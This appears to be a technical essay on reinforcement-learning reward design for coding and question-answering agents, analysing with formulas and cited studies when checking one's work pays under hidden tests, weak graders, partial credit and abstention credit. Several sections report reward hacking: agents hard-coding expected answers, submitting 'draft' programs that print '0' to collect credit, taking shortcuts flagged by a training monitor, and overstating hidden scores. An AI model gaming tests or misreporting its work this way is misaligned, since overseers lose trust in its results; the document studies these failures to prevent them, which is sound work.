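The penalty depended on the other attempts in the GRPO group. If some attempt had answered correctly without searching, an attempt that searched lost part of its reward. If every correct attempt had needed one search, an attempt that searched once lost nothing. This is a good way to avoid discouraging searches that the model needs.

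In practice, the size of the penalty for unnecessary searches mattered a lot. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Gul and colleagues first tried a mild penalty that multiplied the reward by about 0.9 for one unnecessary search, and Qwen2.5-3B searched once for practically every question. When they used a strict penalty that cut the reward to zero, the model answered 36% of questions without searching, and overall accuracy fell only from 59.8% to 56.4%. It was right about as often on the questions it answered unaided as on those it looked up, so it had learned something about which questions it could answer without searching.

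Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples with a random number of searches, from zero to two, which taught it to try different amounts but not when to search. Without this step, the strict penalty made the model stop searching altogether on two harder datasets, and accuracy on one of them, HotPotQA, was 27% instead of 53%. This supports the simpler explanation for the fixed habit in the file-reading task and suggests that a designer should make sure the starting model sometimes checks and sometimes doesn't.

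Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. Within 50 training steps, every version of the model asked for help every time, including those trained on varied examples. The optimal policy would still have answered questions the model knew without asking for help, but always asking was easier to discover.

Two studies of models that answer questions about images found opposite problems. In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), removing the search penalty sent the search rate to nearly 100%, while keeping it gave a comparable reward with far fewer searches. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested a flat penalty of the same kind, a factor of 0.9 for any tool use, and found that it could make the model "tool-shy" on questions that needed a search. So a factor of about 0.9 was too weak to change the habit in one experiment and strong enough to suppress useful searches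 in another. A designer should try several penalties rather than copy one from another project, and look at the search or checking rate separately for easy and hard tasks.

A separate model can also decide when to check, instead of the agent. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action that a coding agent proposed. The model compared the action with alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost, not counting the cost of running the small model. When the agent compared alternatives itself at every step, it solved 75.3% at 3.35 times the original cost. The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the saving over constant checking is large and doesn't depend on the agent's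 reward.

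## Grading with hidden tests

Suppose the agent working on the Django bug can see and run the official tests. It should run them, because they show exactly what reward its patch will get, and fixing a failure can earn the full point. Once the patch passes, though, further checks can't raise the reward, so another check is worth −c. A bound reporter could even lose a point it had already secured if it found a fault it couldn't repair.

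An agent trained this way learns to run the tests it is given and then stop, which is a problem when nobody has written good tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) compared coding agents with and without access to the grading tests. Agents with access passed the tests, but the library the user wanted was unused or missing. Agents without access built too little of the library.

Hiding the tests gives the agent a reason to look for faults itself. Its own checks are then its only evidence about the reward, and their value depends on how well they predict the results of the hidden tests.

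### How well agents predict the hidden result

In *OWE-Bench* (2026), 14 models made eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt. They could usually test their work on example cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, finished work scored 18 points higher out of 100 on the examples than on the hidden cases. When the models predicted their hidden scores from the logs of their own runs, they overestimated by 21 points on average. One in seven software attempts passed every example check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

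The examples were still useful for comparing versions. Picking the attempt with the highest example score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice. So a check can be worth running because it leads to a better version, even if it can't show whether that version is good enough.

More of the same checking didn't help much. In half the runs, the agent named a risk that its work wouldn't generalize, but its forecasts were just as inflated as in the other runs. The gap averaged 10.6 points when the examples resembled the hidden cases and 23.8 when they were designed to differ. An agent that keeps testing on the examples it already has will probably miss whatever they leave out.

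*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its tests. In its 30 tasks, agents write whole programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Each visible test covers a single feature, such as joining two tables or grouping rows in a database. The held-out tests combine these features, for example in one query that joins two tables and groups the result. They add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets.

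Nearly every agent got close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its features worked alone but couldn't share information. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

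An agent could have found many of these faults by writing its own tests that combined two features. Such a check could have a high V if the reward came from the held-out tests, but it would be worth −c if the reward came from the visible tests and they already passed. *SpecBench* didn't train any models, so it can't show whether rewarding agents on held-out tests would teach them to write such checks.

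Zhao and colleagues tried adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on a compiler task because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code.

### What weak hidden tests do to V

Hidden tests can also miss faults. With no credit for admitting failure and no penalty for false claims, a and L are zero and w is just q. A free reporter never gains by admitting a failure, so its formula becomes

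V = (1 − p)ds(1 − q) − c.

For a bound reporter, the same substitution gives

V = (1 − p)d(s − q) − c.

A bound reporter can therefore gain from checking only if it repairs the faults it finds more often than the grader passes wrong work. In the worked example, where p = 0.4, d = 0.6, s = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the results are:

| Share of wrong work the tests pass (q) | V for a free reporter | V for a bound reporter |
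|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 0.2 | +0.094 | +0.058 |
| 0.5 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | −0.014 | −0.158 |

Checking stops being worthwhile at q = 0.72 for the free reporter and at q = 0.36 for the bound one. So a test suite with q between these values encourages the free reporter to check its work but is too weak to encourage the bound reporter, which is honest, to do so.

An average q can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the tests always catch the agent's faults on half the tasks and never catch them on the other half. The average q is 0.5, and the average V for a free reporter is +0.04. But V is +0.13 on the first half, where training would encourage checking, and −0.05 on the second, where training would discourage it.

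A weak test passes the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out like random noise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short Python problems. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per problem. On the 77 problems that an audit had marked as weakly tested, 45.9% of the answers rewarded by the original tests failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

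The audit took little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the untrained model and counted how many of the answers that passed the original tests failed the larger set. The result predicted fairly well where training would reward wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The weak tests did surprisingly little harm to the trained model's ability. On new problems, the version trained with the larger test set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the 90% confidence interval included zero. This is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but the models wrote single answers of at most 640 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether weak tests would lead an agent to stop checking its work over a long task.

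### When the tests reject correct work

Let r be the probability that the grader rejects correct work. Correct work then earns 1 − r on average, and a repair raises the reward by only 1 − q − r. For a free reporter, with a and L still at zero,

V = (1 − p)ds(1 − q − r) − c.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same factor, 1 − q − r, for how strongly GRPO favours correct answers over wrong ones. Correct answers become more common if the factor is positive, and wrong answers take over if it is negative. They confirmed this by adding artificial grading errors while training a small model on Python tasks. In their analysis, grading errors slow learning but don't change its final result as long as the factor stays positive.

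That conclusion doesn't hold for checking, because c doesn't shrink with the factor. In the worked example, V turns negative once 1 − q − r falls below 0.28. An agent could therefore keep getting better at its tasks while learning to check its work less.

These formulas assume that grading errors depend only on whether the work is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grading errors, states the same assumption for its own model. But some tasks have tests that reject nearly every correct solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. An agent can fix the problem, test the fix thoroughly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. None of its own checks could have revealed this, so V is −c.

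OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The rate is probably lower among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit, since a flawed test can make a model fail. Still, the flawed tasks among the 138 it did audit make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

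If every attempt at such a task fails, the main loss is computing time, but a few successes can do more harm. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter name from Django's release history. Rewarding that success would strengthen the model's reliance on memory, while a more careful agent that didn't remember the name would get no reward.

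OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. A designer should therefore assume that q and r are both above zero until an audit shows otherwise.

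### Cleaning up the tasks and the reward

The Qwen Team tried two remedies in *The Verification Horizon*. In the first, a language-model agent explored each task's code and tests, then judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Judging whether the tests matched was harder, and the agent's best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for this on human-labelled tasks was 81%.

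The judge found far more bad tasks among those that a model never solved than among those it usually solved. After the team removed the tasks the judge rejected, RL produced a model that did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team didn't measure checking, but the formula suggests that removing those tasks should encourage it too, since a repair on them earns little or no reward.

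The second remedy dealt with agents that passed by taking a shortcut instead of solving the task. Hidden tests don't prevent this if the agent can get the answer some other way, and an agent that already has the answer gains nothing by checking its work. The Qwen Team added a monitor that examined the whole record of each attempt and reduced the reward for shortcuts. The team updated the list of shortcuts during training as the model found new ones.

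| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |

These improvements are large, but the monitor also supplied the labels for this comparison, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass. Without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could keep rising late in training while clean passes fell sharply, so a designer watching only the reward could have missed the problem.

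### What a failed hidden test proves

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested whether a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is a sign of cheating. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

In 14 cases, an agent's program passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Gabor and colleagues classified seven of these as cheating. Three others used a rule of thumb that didn't solve the problem in general. The remaining four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

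The held-out tests also missed some bad work. Three programs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used rules of thumb instead of general solutions, yet passed every visible and held-out test. The held-out tests were a random part of the same collection as the visible ones, so they tended to have the same gaps. Hiding some of the existing tests stops an agent from fitting its work to them, but it won't necessarily lower q. To lower q, the hidden tests have to cover something new, as the combined tests in *SpecBench* do.

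In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that a solution can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary mistake. They therefore had a language model read each solution alongside both sets of tests, and counted only the cases it judged to be cheating. The model's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", but deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they examined. Much more often, features didn't work together or the programs missed edge cases. A better check might catch such honest mistakes, so a large gap may be a reason to improve d rather than to accuse the agent of cheating. Fines for false claims also need care, because they would fall on honest agents too.

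### Estimating q from passed work

A designer can estimate q by auditing a sample of work that the grader passed. One reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose tasks at random and take one passing attempt at each from the current version of the model. Weak tests pass the same faults repeatedly, so many attempts at a few tasks would reveal much less.
2. Run each result beside a reference solution on new inputs that the task description covers, and flag any differences.
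3. Write a test for each suspected fault, and discard the test if the reference solution fails it.
4. Have at least two reviewers label each flagged result as right, wrong or uncertain, using the task description as the standard.
5. Calculate e, the share of passed work that is wrong. Count the uncertain cases first as right and then as wrong, to get a lower and an upper estimate.
6. Convert e into q using the grader's pass rate, m.

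The conversion matters because e and q are different quantities. The audit gives the probability that passed work is wrong, whereas q is the probability that wrong work passes. If all the work that failed really was wrong, then

q = em / (em + 1 − m).

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this kind of audit on 873 patches from a coding agent's training data that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. When Rajan ran them, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case the issue described. A language model then judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and most of the other differences were harmless. With e at 6.9%, q would be about 0.09 if the grader passed 60% of all attempts and about 0.38 if it passed 90%.

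*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a familiar benchmark, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If both the old and new tests rejected only wrong patches, then 16.6% of the agent's patches were wrong but passed the old tests, and another 21.2% were wrong and failed them. This gives a rough estimate of 0.44 for q. At that level, checking in the worked example would still be worthwhile for a free reporter but not for a bound one. OpenAI's audit gives reason to doubt that the old tests rejected only wrong patches, and accounting for any correct patches they rejected would raise q.

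Model-written tests need to be checked against the reference solution, because in Rajan's experiments 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to catch wrong patches also failed on the reference fix. *TestJack* (2026) also runs this check, and it writes its tests from the task description so that they don't penalize a valid solution for differing from the reference. Rajan also cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which found that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones.

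Reviewers will often be unsure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit in which people examined 77 suspicious patches and labelled 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. If they had been forced to choose, the estimate would have depended mostly on their guesses. All three of Rajan's reviewers were language models, and counting a patch as wrong when either of the first two labelled it wrong raised the figure from 6.9% to 10.5%.

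Sometimes a stronger grader already exists. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 passing programs to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site, and the judge rejected only four. Even then, estimating e takes a fairly large sample. If 7 of 100 passed results are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for e runs from about 3% to 14%. At a pass rate of 60%, that puts q between 0.05 and 0.17.

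The value of a check depends most directly on q for the faults that the agent's own checks find, which may be easier for the grader to catch than the average fault. A designer can measure this q without any conversion by collecting attempts in which a check found a real fault and the agent repaired it, then running the grader on the version from just before each repair. If 30 of 100 such versions pass, q for those faults is 0.3. If the grader also accepts all correct work, each repair added 0.7 to the reward on average.

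## Giving partial credit

An agent gains less from repairing broken work when that work already earns some reward. Weak tests can cause this by accident, but partial credit does it deliberately, usually by setting the reward to the fraction of hidden tests that the work passes.

Suppose wrong work earns a reward of g. Fixing the last fault then adds only 1 − g, so V is (1 − p)ds(1 − g) − c. This is the formula for a free reporter facing weak tests, with g in place of q. It also holds for a bound reporter if the agent gets the same g whether or not it reports the fault.

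In the worked example, V falls from +0.13 without partial credit to −0.014 at g = 0.8. An agent whose incorrect work is usually almost correct therefore has little reason to look for the remaining error.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, describes an agent that was building a C compiler and submitted its work after seeing 778 of 780 visible tests pass. It scored zero because the grading was pass-or-fail. With proportional credit, the same result on the official tests would have earned 0.997, and fixing the last two failures would have added less than 0.003.

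### Work with several faults

Partial credit has the opposite effect when the work has several faults and the agent probably can't fix them all. Suppose a patch has three faults, each of which causes a third of the tests to fail. The agent can run one check for each fault. Each check lowers the reward by 0.05 and has a 0.3 probability of leading to a repair.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the agent earns the point only if all three repairs succeed, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. The three checks deduct 0.15 from the reward, so they change the expected reward by −0.123. With proportional credit, each check has a 0.3 probability of earning a third of a point. The three checks then earn 0.30 on average, for a net gain of 0.15.

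An agent could save some of the cost by stopping as soon as a repair fails. The value of its next check would then depend on how many faults were left:

| Faults left | Pass-or-fail reward | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.043 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.025 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

With pass-or-fail reward, the first check isn't worth running, even counting what the agent can go on to earn if the repair succeeds. Proportional credit makes the first check worthwhile but the last one much less valuable.

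The benefit of checking depends on how many tests each fault affects. If each fault made only a tenth of the tests fail, the three checks would gain 0.09 in reward and still lose 0.15. In this example, a check increases the net reward only if the fault it looks for makes more than a sixth of the tests fail.

Partial credit also lets GRPO learn from tasks that the agent never completes. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate that a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal in 43% of groups of eight attempts when the agent passes 10% of the time, and in 66% when it passes 5%. At the 2.7% pass rate for the three-fault patch, the figure would be 80%. Partial credit can still rank the attempts in such a group by how many faults they fixed.

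### Faster learning, similar results

Most experiments on partial credit measure how many coding problems the trained model solves, not how often it checks its work, so any effect on V has to be inferred. In several of them, the model writes a whole program in one go and can't run it before submitting it.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a pass-or-fail reward and with partial credit based on the share of tests passed. In the main comparison, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. By the end, the model solved 40.9% of new problems on a single try with partial credit and 40.6% without it. On 97% of the 3,521 training problems, either both versions solved the problem at least once or neither did.

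With 16 tries per problem, the pass-or-fail version did better in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help consistently, and neither did switching from partial credit to pass-or-fail a third of the way through training.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which every attempt in the group had failed, where partial credit ought to help most. A language model judged whether each program was nearly right or took a wrong approach, and 318 problems had programs of both kinds. In 36.5% of those, some program with a wrong approach passed more tests than any that was nearly right. One slow program passed 84% of its tests before timing out, while a program closer to the right idea passed fewer because of a logical error.

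An agent with tools could time such a program on a large input and discover that it was too slow. But if the program already earned 0.84, rewriting it could add only 0.16 to the reward. With the other numbers from the worked example, V would be −0.02.

Partial credit can also delay learning when V is positive. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, a mediocre output can take probability away from a better but rarer one. In that model, the push on each output is its probability multiplied by its advantage.

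Suppose 40% of attempts skip testing and earn a reward of 0.8, 2% test their work and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.34, so attempts that skip testing have an advantage of 0.46 and attempts that test have an advantage of 0.66. Weighted by how often each occurs, the push toward skipping is 0.184 (0.40 × 0.46) and the push toward testing is 0.013 (0.02 × 0.66). With a pass-or-fail reward, only the attempts that tested would have a positive advantage.

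Shang and colleagues also trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, a model rewarded 0.5 for each could end up learning only the easier one, while a model given a pass-or-fail reward could learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the pass-or-fail reward. So a designer should check how often the starting model gets full marks as well as partial credit.

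Two other experiments found no lasting benefit:

- *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning model, compared the two rewards on a 24-billion-parameter model. Proportional credit let the team discard three times less data, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its answers also grew longer more slowly. That might mean less checking within the reasoning, though length is a poor measure of it.
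- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gave programs more credit for handling larger inputs, in steps of a sixth of a point. This made the reward smoother but didn't improve the final solve rate.

### Credit for merely running

Some partial credit is much easier to earn than a correct answer. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs in Lua, a less common language. Their usual reward was pass-or-fail. In two extra runs, they also gave a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer.

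The model learned to collect the 0.2. It often said it was writing a "draft" and produced a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". On held-out problems of the kind used in training, the two models solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained with the usual reward. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, where they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. Some of this smaller gap could be chance, since two repeat runs of the usual training scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

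A short calculation shows why the draft was attractive. Let x be the probability that a serious attempt is correct and y the probability that it crashes. It earns

x + 0.2(1 − x − y)

on average, which is more than the draft's guaranteed 0.2 only if x is greater than y/4. If serious attempts crashed 60% of the time, they would have to be correct more than 15% of the time. Before training, the model solved 11% of the problems on the second benchmark.

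Checking a program that prints "0" is worth −c, because the agent isn't trying to solve the problem. The 0.2 rewards the agent for giving up without requiring it to say that it has. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and models hard-coded the expected answers.

A small reward for formatting is less risky. Magistral's reward included 0.1 for putting the answer in the required format. The model can get that 0.1 as easily with a serious attempt as with a lazy one, so the formatting reward doesn't make giving up the safer choice.

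### Making the last repair worth more

Partial credit can still leave a substantial reward for the last repair if the reward rises faster as the program nears passing every test. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of (k/n)², where n is the number of tests and k is the number the program passes before its first failure. A program that fails after passing 80% of the tests earns 0.64, so fixing it adds 0.36, compared with 0.2 if the reward were k/n.

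They trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to improve its own programs, using three rewards. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the model solved 55.2% of problems on a single try before training. It solved 55.4% after training with a pass-or-fail reward, 59.9% with a linear one and 61.6% with the squared one. Partial credit did much better here than in the study by Li and colleagues, perhaps because this model had learned almost nothing from the pass-or-fail reward.

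Fu and colleagues also came closest to measuring how much a model checks its work. With the squared reward, the average number of rounds in which the model reviewed its program fell from 9.26 to 8.66, while the average response grew from about 10,300 tokens to 17,600. But the scaffold normally stopped only after eight consecutive versions had passed the public tests, so the number of rounds is weak evidence of the model's own tendency to check. The researchers didn't report these figures for the other two rewards.

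A designer can also add a bonus for passing every test. The table applies four rewards to the worked example with one fault left and to the three-fault patch, and x is the share of tests passed.

| Reward | V with one fault left, at x = 0.8 | Value of three checks on three faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if x = 1, otherwise 0 | +0.13 | −0.123 |
| x | −0.014 | +0.15 |
| x² | +0.015 | +0.01 |
| x/2, plus 1/2 if x = 1 | +0.058 | +0.014 |

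The last two rewards make checking worthwhile in both cases. In a mixture like the one in the last row, V stays positive in both cases as long as proportional credit makes up between about 45% and 90% of the total.

The squared reward in the table counts every test passed. If it stopped counting at the first failure, as in *RefineRL*, repairing a later fault would not increase the reward until the agent had repaired the earlier ones. The three checks would then be worth −0.07, so counting every test is better if the agent may find faults in any order.

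The incentive to check depends on how much more correct work earns than wrong work, so ranking correct work higher isn't enough. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* limits its extra credits, including one for tests that catch faulty patches, so that every correct patch earns more than every wrong one. That is a sensible safeguard, but proportional credit also ranks a full pass above a partial one, and its V is still −0.014 at g = 0.8.

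### Choosing which tests count

A simple pass rate gives most of the credit for whatever most of the tests cover. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that this was often something the model could already do. On 53% of the problems in one training collection, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time.

Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of roughly

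e^(−αρ) / N,

where ρ is the share of attempts that pass the test, N is approximately the number of tests with a similar ρ, and α sets how strongly the reward favours hard tests. Suppose every attempt passes nine tests and few pass the tenth. With a plain pass rate, the tenth test is worth 0.1. Dividing by N makes it count as much as the other nine together, and the exponential term raises its share further. A program that fails only that test would then earn less than half of the available credit instead of 0.9. In the worked example, this would raise V from −0.032 to at least +0.04.

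VeRPO also pays for passing the whole test suite, with a discount for each extra attempt. In the team's comparison, Qwen3-8B could make up to four attempts at each problem and saw test results in between. The solve rates on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, were:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests only | 37.6% |
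| Weighted tests and full-pass reward | 40.4% |

The plain pass rate did worse than pass-or-fail on three of the five benchmarks in this comparison. Li and colleagues found no benefit from weighting tests by difficulty, possibly because they didn't correct for the number of easy tests.

Tests of existing behaviour need separate treatment, because otherwise an agent can gain credit for a new feature while breaking an old one. *WEAVE* (2026) subtracts a penalty for such breakages from a reward that combines partial credit with a term for solving the whole task. Mehta and colleagues used a stricter rule, setting the reward to the share of new requirements met, or to zero if any existing test failed. Under this rule, a patch that meets all 12 requirements but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets zero. Finding and fixing that breakage can therefore raise the reward from zero to the full amount,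 compared with a gain of only a twelfth for one missed requirement.

They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks with this approach. Its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The researchers then compared attempts from before and after training. The original model tended to test only cases its code already handled, while the trained model based its tests on the requirements and kept track of what it mustn't break. The median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

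This is the most direct evidence here that an agent can learn to check its work better with partial credit. But every pair of attempts the researchers read came from a task that only the trained model solved, and they did not do a comparison run with a pass-or-fail reward.

The small penalty for checking may have helped. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, so under this reward a full repair would typically have added only 0.14 if nothing else was broken. With that gain, V in the worked example is −0.025. But the reward had no length penalty, and the researchers excluded attempts that hit the length limit from the training update, so c was probably close to zero, and with c at zero V would be +0.025. Designers who use partial credit should therefore be especially careful about penalizing length.

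## Setting the credit for abstaining or reporting unfinished work

Partial credit rewards unfinished work whether or not the agent says it is unfinished. A designer can instead reward the agent for saying so by setting a, the reward for abstaining or reporting unfinished work, above zero.

Most experiments with this credit use question answering, where the model abstains by saying "I don't know" rather than by handing over an unfinished patch. The incentives are the same, but a model can often decide whether to answer a question without running anything. The experiments therefore show how the credit changes what a model claims, but give only indirect evidence about whether it changes how much a model checks its work.

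### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A plain pass-or-fail reward gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because at least one answer must have some chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.

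They argue that this is one reason why language models keep confidently stating falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search doesn't settle the question. The same is true for an agent whose tests are inconclusive.

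*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got slightly more of them right than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the questions included a statement that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got more right than o4-mini.

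### How sure an agent should be before it answers

To make abstaining worthwhile, a designer can penalize wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −L. (Some of the papers write λ for this penalty.) If the answer has probability P of being right, giving it earns P − L(1 − P) on average, which is above zero only if

P > L/(1 + L).

If a correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses 3 points and to 90% if it loses 9. These thresholds follow from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

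A credit for abstaining can have the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns a, the model should answer when P is greater than a. A penalty of L therefore leads to the same choices as a credit of L/(1 + L), as Kalai and colleagues point out. If a design uses both, so that abstaining earns b and a wrong answer earns −L, the equivalent credit is (b + L)/(1 + L).

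The two versions do differ if the designer also subtracts a fixed amount for each check. The penalty version widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1 + L, so the same deduction does less to discourage checking.

### The range of credit that makes checking pay

An agent that can't repair anything gains from a check only if it reports failure when the check finds a problem. In the worked example with s = 0, a sound grader (q = 0) and no penalty (L = 0), an agent that doesn't check gets an average reward of 0.4 by claiming completion or a reward of a by reporting failure, and it chooses whichever is larger.

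With a check, it finds a fault 36% of the time and earns a. The other 64% of the time, the check finds nothing, and the chance that the work is right rises to 0.625. As long as a is below that, the agent then claims completion. All the correct work is among these cases, so they add 0.4 to the expected reward, and

V = 0.36a + 0.4 − 0.05 − max(0.4, a).

V is positive only for a between about 0.14 and 0.55. Below this range, the credit for admitting failure is too small to justify the check. Above it, the agent does better by reporting failure without checking. V peaks at 0.094 when a = p = 0.4. At that point, an agent that hasn't checked expects the same reward from claiming success as from reporting failure, so new evidence is most useful for choosing between them.

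In general, the range runs from c/((1 − p)d) to (p − c)/(1 − (1 − p)d), and the highest V is p(1 − p)d − c. If that is negative, no flat credit makes the check worthwhile. The range moves as the agent improves, as this table shows for the same check:

| Chance that the work is right (p) | Values of a that make V positive | V at a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.29 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 to 0.55 | +0.094 |
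| 0.6 | 0.21 to 0.72 | +0.046 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 to 0.85 | −0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 to 0.90 | −0.026 |

No single credit a works for both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. A designer with a mixed set of tasks has to either set a for the tasks where checking matters most or vary it with difficulty.

An agent that can repair faults needs the credit less. With s back at 0.5, V is +0.13 even when a is zero. V rises to 0.202 at a = 0.4 and turns negative when a reaches about 0.72, so setting the credit too high is a bigger risk here than setting it too low.

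A weak grader narrows the range of a that makes V positive and shifts it upward. A free reporter admits a failure only if a is greater than q, since otherwise it expects at least as much reward from submitting the broken work. If repair is impossible and the grader passes half of all wrong work (q = 0.5), V is positive only for a between 0.64 and 0.73. Above a q of about 0.65, no value of a makes V positive, so credit for honesty can't replace good hidden tests.

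### The same check under two scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows V changing sign, although they were studying evaluation rather than training. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one. Otherwise it abstained, without trying to repair the answer.

| Model | Score with no penalty, without and with the check | Score with a penalty of 1, without and with the check |
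|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's score when errors had no penalty and raised every score when they had a 1-point penalty. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check replaced 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions with abstentions. If errors have no penalty and each abstention earns credit a, the check raises the score when 29a is more than 10, so the break-even credit is about 0.34. For the other three models, it ranges from 0.19 for GPT-5 to 0.29 for Grok 4. These figures don't include the compute used for the extra answer.

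The second answer also helped when the question told the model to make its best guess. In that case, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points for all four models.

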